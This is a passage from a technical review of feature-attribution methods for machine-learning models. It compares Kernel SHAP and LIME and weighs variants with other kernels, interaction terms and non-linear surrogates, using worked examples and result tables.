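| Samples per feature | 65 | 29 | 7 |
| Agreement with the trees' splits (higher is better) | 0.37 / 0.57 | 0.26 / 0.50 | 0.52 / 0.45 |
| Change after replacing top features (higher is better) | 234 / 262 | 331 / 296 | 187 / 171 |
| Change after replacing bottom features (lower is better) | 39.8 / 33.2 | 16.8 / 3.8 | 3.8 / 7.1 |
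| Infidelity (lower is better) | 3.57 / 4.53 | 1.63 / 1.02 | 5.29 / 5.69 |

Kernel SHAP did best on three of these four measures for MQ2008 and Web10K, and LIME did best on all four for Yahoo. Sampling error could explain the reversal, because Yahoo has by far the fewest samples per feature. Kernel SHAP's lists of top features were also the most consistent across sample sizes on MQ2008 and Web10K, but LIME's were the most consistent on Yahoo. If sampling is the cause, Kernel SHAP should improve on Yahoo with more than 5,000 samples, the largest number the study tested.

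Some of the measures are weak evidence. Agreement with the trees' splits compares the attributions with how often each feature appears on the document's path through the trees, but a feature can appear often and barely change the output. The infidelity formula multiplies the attributions by feature values, which suits slopes better than the contributions Kernel SHAP reports. A fifth measure, also called fidelity, is the squared difference between the model's output and the attributions multiplied by the document's feature values. Rahnama and colleagues treat a high value as good, although it is an error, and random attributions ranked first on MQ2008.

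They describe the kernel as the most significant difference between LIME and SHAP. The kernel could well matter with boosted trees, but they never varied it on its own.

### The size of the gaps

These studies did not test the causes they propose. Pereira and colleagues suggest LIME's width, and Amparore and colleagues suggest the different definitions of importance. The results on forests and boosted trees are the most relevant for testing the Shapley weights, and in those results, which method does better depends on the measure and the number of features.

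| Study | Measure | Leader | Size of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira and colleagues | Faithfulness estimate, correct predictions | Kernel SHAP | 0.42 against 0.14, averaged over the bands |
| Pereira and colleagues | Faithfulness estimate, wrong predictions | Kernel SHAP | 0.40 against 0.09, averaged over the bands |
| Pereira and colleagues | Selectivity | LIME, by very little | At most 0.03 |
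| Pereira and colleagues | Stability | LIME | Kernel SHAP changed 2.5 to 10 times as much |
| Amparore and colleagues | Local fidelity, one prediction | LIME | 0.762 against 0.375 |
| Amparore and colleagues | Local concordance, one prediction | Kernel SHAP | 0.949 against 0.78 |
| Doumard and colleagues | Distance from exact Shapley values | Kernel SHAP | LIME farthest of all methods on tables with fewer than six features |
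| Rahnama and colleagues, 40 datasets | Rank correlation, linear regression | Kernel SHAP | 0.920 against 0.885 |
| Rahnama and colleagues, 40 datasets | Rank correlation, logistic regression | LIME | 0.258 against 0.212 |
| Rahnama and colleagues, 40 datasets | Rank correlation, naive Bayes | Kernel SHAP | 0.228 against 0.137 |
| Carmichael and Scheirer | Error in known contributions, tabular data | Kernel SHAP | 0.000–0.003 against 0.062–0.949 |
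| Rahnama and colleagues, neural ranking | Overlap with the true top features, 2nd-ranked document | Modified LIME | 2.12–2.46 against 1.96; official LIME 1.94 |
| Rahnama and colleagues, LambdaMART | Agreement with splits, MQ2008 | Kernel SHAP | 0.57 against 0.37 |
| Rahnama and colleagues, LambdaMART | Agreement with splits, Web10K | Kernel SHAP | 0.50 against 0.26 |
| Rahnama and colleagues, LambdaMART | Agreement with splits, Yahoo | LIME | 0.52 against 0.45 |

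## Regressions with other weights or with interaction terms

If the Shapley weights or the linear form make Kernel SHAP less faithful, changing one of them should reduce the loss. Covert and Lee point out that different weighting kernels lead to different recognisable coefficients, so there are many alternatives to try. Most experiments with these alternatives measured rankings or estimation error rather than local fidelity, so some of the evidence has to come from worked examples.

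### Other weights with exact endpoints

The smallest change is to keep the endpoint constraints and replace only the finite weights. For a kernel $k$ scaled so that the weights of all coalitions that contain debt but not income add up to 1, the general solution by Hiraki and colleagues is

$$\phi_j = A_j + \frac{1}{M}\Bigl[v(N) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i} A_i\Bigr], \qquad A_j = \sum_{S \ni j,\ S \neq N} k(|S|)\,v(S)$$

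The term in brackets is the unallocated remainder, which the features share equally.

Hiraki and colleagues propose two kernels that, like LIME's, give more weight to samples closer to the instance. One is proportional to the number of features present, and the other doubles with each additional feature. The table applies the formula to the review model, which flags an applicant only if she has three particular traits. The data also has seven columns that the model ignores.

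| Finite weights | Each of the three traits | Each of the seven ignored columns |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley kernel | 0.333 | 0 |
| Equal | 0.275 | 0.025 |
| Proportional to size | 0.310 | 0.010 |
| Doubling with each feature | 0.411 | −0.033 |

Only the Shapley kernel gives zero to the ignored columns. Game theorists say a method has the *dummy* property if it gives no credit to a feature that never changes the output. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) proves a uniqueness theorem which implies that, among regressions with kernels based on coalition size, only the Shapley kernel combines exact endpoints with the dummy property. Equal Surplus is an extreme case of the other kernels, since it gives finite weight only to coalitions of one feature. No single trait triggers a review, so Equal Surplus gives all ten columns 0.1.

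The gain in local fidelity is small. Take the neighbourhood in which each feature is present with probability $p = 2/3$. The doubling kernel's surrogate has an R² of −0.04 there, against −0.07 for Kernel SHAP and 0.63 for a linear fit without constraints. As with equal weights, the exact endpoints fix the surrogate's average output, which is now

$$v(\varnothing) + p\,\bigl[v(N) - v(\varnothing)\bigr]$$

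In this case the average is 0.67, while the model's own average is 0.30, and no choice of finite weights can close that gap.

The doubling kernel helps more with rankings. When a fourth trait added 0.4 to the review model's score, Kernel SHAP ranked it above the three interacting traits, although removing it had the least effect. The doubling kernel gives the interacting traits 0.41 each and the fourth trait 0.37, which is the better order for this applicant. Hiraki and colleagues ran no experiments and call the behaviour of their kernels on real data an open empirical question.

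### Weights without exact endpoints

Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, drop the requirement that the attributions add up to the prediction. They group a feature's contributions by coalition size. Let $\Delta_j(i)$ be the average change in output when feature $i$ joins a coalition of $j-1$ other features. The Shapley value is the plain average of $\Delta_1(i), \dots, \Delta_M(i)$, and WeightedSHAP is a weighted one:

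$$\phi_i^{w} = \sum_{j=1}^{M} w_j\,\Delta_j(i), \qquad w_j \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{M} w_j = 1$$

For a trait in the review model, with the seven ignored columns left out, $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are 0 and $\Delta_3$ is 1, so the attribution is $w_3$. Equal weights give 1/3. Putting half the weight on $\Delta_3$ gives 1/2, and the three attributions add up to 1.5. Linearity, symmetry and the dummy property hold for any choice of weights. Kwon and Zou don't consider a fixed total necessary, because multiplying every attribution by the same constant doesn't change their ranking.

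WeightedSHAP chooses the weights from 13 candidates, which include the Shapley value and the two extremes $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_M$. The criterion resembles an insertion test: it reveals the features in order of importance and sums the distance between the original prediction and the prediction recovered at each step, so lower is better. Since the Shapley value is one of the candidates, WeightedSHAP can never do worse than it on this criterion, and a lower score is partly a result of how the weights are chosen.

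In one simulation, Kwon and Zou explained a linear model of 100 features, with a correlation of 0.6 between each pair. WeightedSHAP scored 0.77, $\Delta_M$ alone 1.49 and the Shapley value 1.65. The weights matter even though a linear model has no interactions, because Kwon and Zou used the conditional value function, under which a correlated feature stands in for a missing one and its contribution depends on what else is present. Under the marginal rule that Kernel SHAP normally uses, all the $\Delta_j$ would be equal and every weighting would give the same answer. The simulation is evidence against equal weights for conditional Shapley values, but it doesn't reveal a fault in standard Kernel SHAP.

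The results on real data are more persuasive. Kwon and Zou trained boosted trees on four regression and four classification datasets, and also measured how well the top-ranked features recovered the model's accuracy on the true outcomes. They had not chosen the weights for that purpose. On the airfoil dataset, WeightedSHAP reached a mean squared error of 0.53 with ten features, and the Shapley ranking's error never fell that low. On a fraud dataset, WeightedSHAP reached an AUC (a measure of how well a classifier separates two classes) of 0.995 with 14 features, and the Shapley ranking's AUC was always lower. These tests still evaluate the order of the features under a conditional value function, not how well a surrogate predicts the model's output nearby.

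Putting more weight on large coalitions also increases estimation error. In the simulation, the error was 6.16 for the Shapley value, 7.90 for WeightedSHAP and 9.23 for $\Delta_M$ alone. LIME has a similar problem with narrow kernels, where the most local information is the least stable. Choosing the weights adds little computation time. On the fraud data, it took 0.18 seconds per prediction, compared with 20.7 seconds for estimating the contributions.

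*Kernel Banzhaf* (Liu, Witter and colleagues, 2024) estimates Banzhaf values by fitting an equal-weight regression to a sample of coalitions, coding a present feature as +1/2 and a missing one as −1/2. Banzhaf values need not add up to the prediction, but if two features are merged into one, the merged feature's attribution is the sum of the two original attributions. Shapley values lack this property.

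Liu and colleagues tested the method on eight datasets with 8 to 241 features, using 20 model evaluations per feature. On the Adult census data, the median squared error relative to the size of the exact values was 0.0006, compared with 0.0116 for Monte Carlo sampling and 0.0482 for a variant that reuses its samples. They also prove that a number of evaluations roughly proportional to $M \log M$ is enough, which is similar to Musco and Witter's result for Shapley values. An equal-weight explanation therefore takes about as much computation as Kernel SHAP. But the experiments compare estimators of the same Banzhaf values, so they don't test whether those values are more faithful than Shapley values.

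The paper reports the regression's squared error divided by the squared size of the fitted values, with a median of around 100. This ratio could mislead as a measure of fit because the regression has no intercept, which makes the ratio large whenever the model's average output is far from zero. In the loan example it is 2.6, and adding the average output as an intercept reduces it to 0.18 without changing either coefficient. Predictions from Kernel Banzhaf require that intercept. With it, the surrogate is the best linear fit under equal weights, so no experiment is needed to confirm the recovery for that neighbourhood.

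### Interaction terms in the explanation

Faith-Shap leaves the Shapley kernel and the endpoint constraints alone and changes the form of the surrogate. With interactions up to order two, the surrogate is

$$g(S) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq S}\phi_{ij}$$

and the method finds the coefficients that minimise Kernel SHAP's weighted squared error. Tsai and colleagues prove that this is the only best-fit explanation of its kind with linearity, symmetry, the dummy property and a correct total, each extended to interactions. The numbers for single features, however, are no longer Shapley values, and they depend on the highest order the user allows.

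In the review model, Faith-Shap with pairs gives each trait a coefficient of −1/6 and each pair of traits +1/2. The surrogate outputs −0.17 for an applicant with one trait, 0.17 for two and exactly 1 for three. Its total squared error over the eight coalitions is 0.17, compared with 1.67 for Kernel SHAP and 0.50 for the best linear fit. Fitting the pairwise surrogate with equal weights and no constraints would lower the error only to 0.125. Together, the Shapley weights and exact endpoints more than triple the error of a linear surrogate but increase that of a pairwise one by only a third.

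The next table compares R² for the same model across neighbourhoods, again with $p$ as the probability that a feature is present:

| Neighbourhood | Kernel SHAP | Doubling kernel, exact endpoints | Local linear fit | Faith-Shap with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 0.267$ (default LIME) | −5.29 | −6.84 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| $p = 0.5$ | −0.90 | −1.05 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| $p = 2/3$ | −0.07 | −0.04 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
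| $p = 0.9$ | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

Faith-Shap fits better than the local linear regression in three of the four neighbourhoods, even though only the linear regression uses weights specific to each neighbourhood. For this model, Kernel SHAP's poor fit therefore comes mainly from forcing a linear surrogate through both endpoints. The model has a single three-way interaction, which pairwise terms can approximate well. Pairwise terms would remove less of the error in a model with interactions among many features.

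Experiments with trained models are consistent with this. *shapiq* (2024) reports R² under the Shapley weighting for surrogates of increasing order. In real applications, adding just pairwise interactions to ordinary Shapley values greatly improved the fit. On synthetic games with a single interaction, low-order surrogates fit worse as the interaction involved more features. For Faith-Shap, R² under these weights cannot fall as the order rises, because each surrogate includes the simpler ones as special cases, so the informative result is how much R² rises from single features to pairs. A test under local weights would be more relevant to the comparison with LIME.

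Tsai and colleagues give an example in which single-feature attributions reveal almost nothing. Eleven people can join a task. One person alone earns nothing, and a larger group earns 1 per member minus 0.2 for every pair in it, because some pairs don't cooperate. All eleven together earn $11 - 0.2 \times 55 = 0$, so everyone's Shapley value is zero and Kernel SHAP's surrogate predicts zero for every group, even though a group of six earns 3. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.19, and predicts about 2.86 for the group of six. The values from another index, Shapley-Taylor, also add up to what all eleven earn, but it bases each person's value only on what that person earns alone, and here it gives zero to every person and every pair.

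Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *KernelSHAP-IQ*, estimate a different set of interactions, the *Shapley interaction index*. For a pair, the index averages the joint effect of the two features beyond their separate effects, over coalitions of the other features. The method works in stages. It fits the Shapley values, subtracts the resulting surrogate from the model's outputs, and fits the pairs to what is left, with a kernel adapted to pairs. The corrected surrogate is

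$$g_2(S) = g_1(S) - \frac12 \sum_{|\{i,j\} \cap S| = 1} I_{ij}$$

where $g_1$ is Kernel SHAP's surrogate and $I_{ij}$ is the interaction index. The sum covers pairs with exactly one feature present. In the loan example, Kernel SHAP predicts 0.175 for someone with high debt but normal income. Subtracting half of the 0.15 interaction gives 0.10, the model's actual output.

The raw indices don't add up to the prediction, so the method subtracts part of each interaction from the single-feature values to restore the total. Fumagalli and colleagues illustrate the effect with a house-price model trained on California data. For a house in San Francisco, the Shapley values of longitude and latitude were both positive. Once the explanation included pairs of features, latitude's own contribution fell almost to zero, and most of it moved to the combination of the two. This describes the model better,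 because the price depends on location, which neither coordinate determines alone.

On bike-rental and California housing data, KernelSHAP-IQ estimated interactions with clearly less error than three sampling methods. It has been proven to converge to the right values for pairs, but for higher orders the claim relies on a conjecture that was checked numerically. Errors at lower orders also carry over to higher ones, because each stage starts from what the previous stage left unexplained.

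Interaction terms make an explanation longer and harder to read. A table with ten columns has 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and one with 100 columns has 4,950 pairs. The single-feature numbers also lose their simple meaning. In the review model, Faith-Shap gives each of the three traits a negative number although no trait ever lowers the score, so a loan officer would draw the wrong conclusion unless she also added the numbers for the pairs.

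The number of extra model queries needed for a pairwise explanation depends on how many columns the table has. With ten columns, the SHAP library already evaluates all 1,022 coalitions, so no further queries are needed. With 100 columns, there are 5,050 coefficients to estimate but the default budget is 2,248 coalitions, so the user has to run more evaluations or decide in advance which pairs to include.

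### Interaction terms that only improve the estimate

Some methods fit interactions but still report ordinary Shapley values. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) replaces the linear surrogate with a Choquet integral, a function that can represent interactions among up to $k$ features. The regression gives the exact Shapley values if it includes every coalition, but the method is meant to approximate them with fewer model evaluations.

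PolySHAP does the same with a polynomial. Fumagalli and colleagues fit any chosen set $\mathcal{I}$ of interaction terms and then divide each one equally among its features:

$$\phi_i^{\text{Shapley}} = \phi_i + \sum_{T \in \mathcal{I},\ T \ni i}\frac{\phi_T}{|T|}$$

In the review model, each trait has a coefficient of −1/6 and belongs to two pairs with coefficients of 1/2 each. The formula gives $-1/6 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/3$, the ordinary Shapley value. The polynomial predicts 0.17 for an applicant with two traits, but PolySHAP returns the linear explanation, which predicts 0.67. Converting the polynomial to Shapley values discards the improvement in fit, so methods of this kind reduce only the sampling error and cannot repair Kernel SHAP's misfit.

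Regressions with interaction terms estimate Shapley values well on tables of moderate width. Fumagalli and colleagues tested PolySHAP on 15 explanation tasks with tabular, image, text and synthetic data, and measured how far its estimates were from the true Shapley values. With paired sampling, adding pairwise terms makes no difference, because Kernel SHAP already gives the same estimates without them. Adding three-way terms did help, and third-order PolySHAP gave the best results on five tabular datasets with 8 to 30 features.

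The regression needs more coalitions than it has terms. For the 14 columns of the Adult data, a full third-order polynomial has 469 terms. For a crime dataset with 101 columns, it would have 171,801, but the experiments used at most 20,000 evaluations. Fumagalli and colleagues therefore included only a small share of the three-way terms on tables with 60 or more columns, and the gains there were modest.

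### Non-linear surrogates

A more radical change is to give up the linear surrogate and the Shapley properties altogether. HF-LIME, the method that *Beyond Linear Surrogates* proposes, draws its samples from a ball around the instance and fits *multivariate adaptive regression splines* (MARS). A spline model of this type adds up hinge functions such as

$$(x_j - t)_+ = \max(0,\ x_j - t)$$

which are zero up to a threshold $t$ and rise in a straight line after it. Products of hinges can represent interactions.

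The experiments covered five datasets, three types of black box and six kernel widths. They included LIME and LEMON, a method that samples in the same way as HF-LIME but fits a linear surrogate. The comparison with LEMON therefore separates the effect of the surrogate's form from that of the sampling. On average, LEMON's RMSE was 47% lower than LIME's, and HF-LIME's was 32% lower than LEMON's. HF-LIME's total reduction relative to LIME was 65%. These are the results at LIME's default width for two of the black boxes (lower is better):

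| Dataset | Random forest: LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME | Neural network: LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.376 | 0.124 | 0.065 | 0.499 | 0.273 | 0.202 |
| Diabetes | 0.247 | 0.100 | 0.062 | 0.242 | 0.145 | 0.139 |
| Breast cancer | 0.367 | 0.065 | 0.040 | 0.985 | 0.228 | 0.287 |
| Credit | 0.320 | 0.145 | 0.090 | 0.650 | 0.321 | 0.308 |
| Liver | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.471 | 0.297 | 0.269 |

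At this width, most of the improvement over LIME comes from the sampling. LIME's RMSE reaches 0.985, even though the outputs are probabilities and a surrogate that always predicted 0.5 could not have an RMSE above 0.5. This suggests that LIME's training samples matched the test neighbourhood poorly, and that the 65% figure is therefore a poor measure of how much splines help.

The comparison between LEMON and HF-LIME is more informative. For the random forests, the splines reduced the error by 27% to 48%. For the neural networks, they reduced it by only 4% on two datasets, and LEMON did better on the breast cancer data, despite the paper's statement that HF-LIME consistently has the lowest error. So the linear form does reduce fidelity, but how much depends on the black box. The splines can also follow a curve in a single feature, so the gain doesn't come from interactions alone. The study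 did not include Kernel SHAP.

HF-LIME's attributions are harder to interpret than its fit. The method scores a feature by adding up the coefficients of the hinges that involve it, but a coefficient doesn't show whether its hinge is active. Suppose a model raises the probability of default only for debts above 25,000, and the applicant owes 10,000. A hinge at 25,000 is zero for her and for similar applicants, but debt would still get the hinge's full coefficient.

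In *Comparative Analysis of Surrogate Model Architectures for LIME for Intrusion Detection Enhancement*, Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene replaced LIME's ridge regression with a decision tree or a random forest to explain four classifiers of network traffic. The decision-tree surrogate had an R² of nearly 1 for all four classifiers under three of the five sampling distributions, while ridge regression's R² was as low as 0.047 for a boosted-tree classifier.

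Those scores are probably too optimistic. The study used only three test instances and describes no check on fresh samples. A decision tree without a depth limit can give each of its 5,000 training rows its own leaf and reproduce them all perfectly, even if it hasn't learned how the black box behaves between them. A tree that large is also no easier to read than many black boxes, and Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene acknowledge that a random-forest surrogate may be less directly interpretable.
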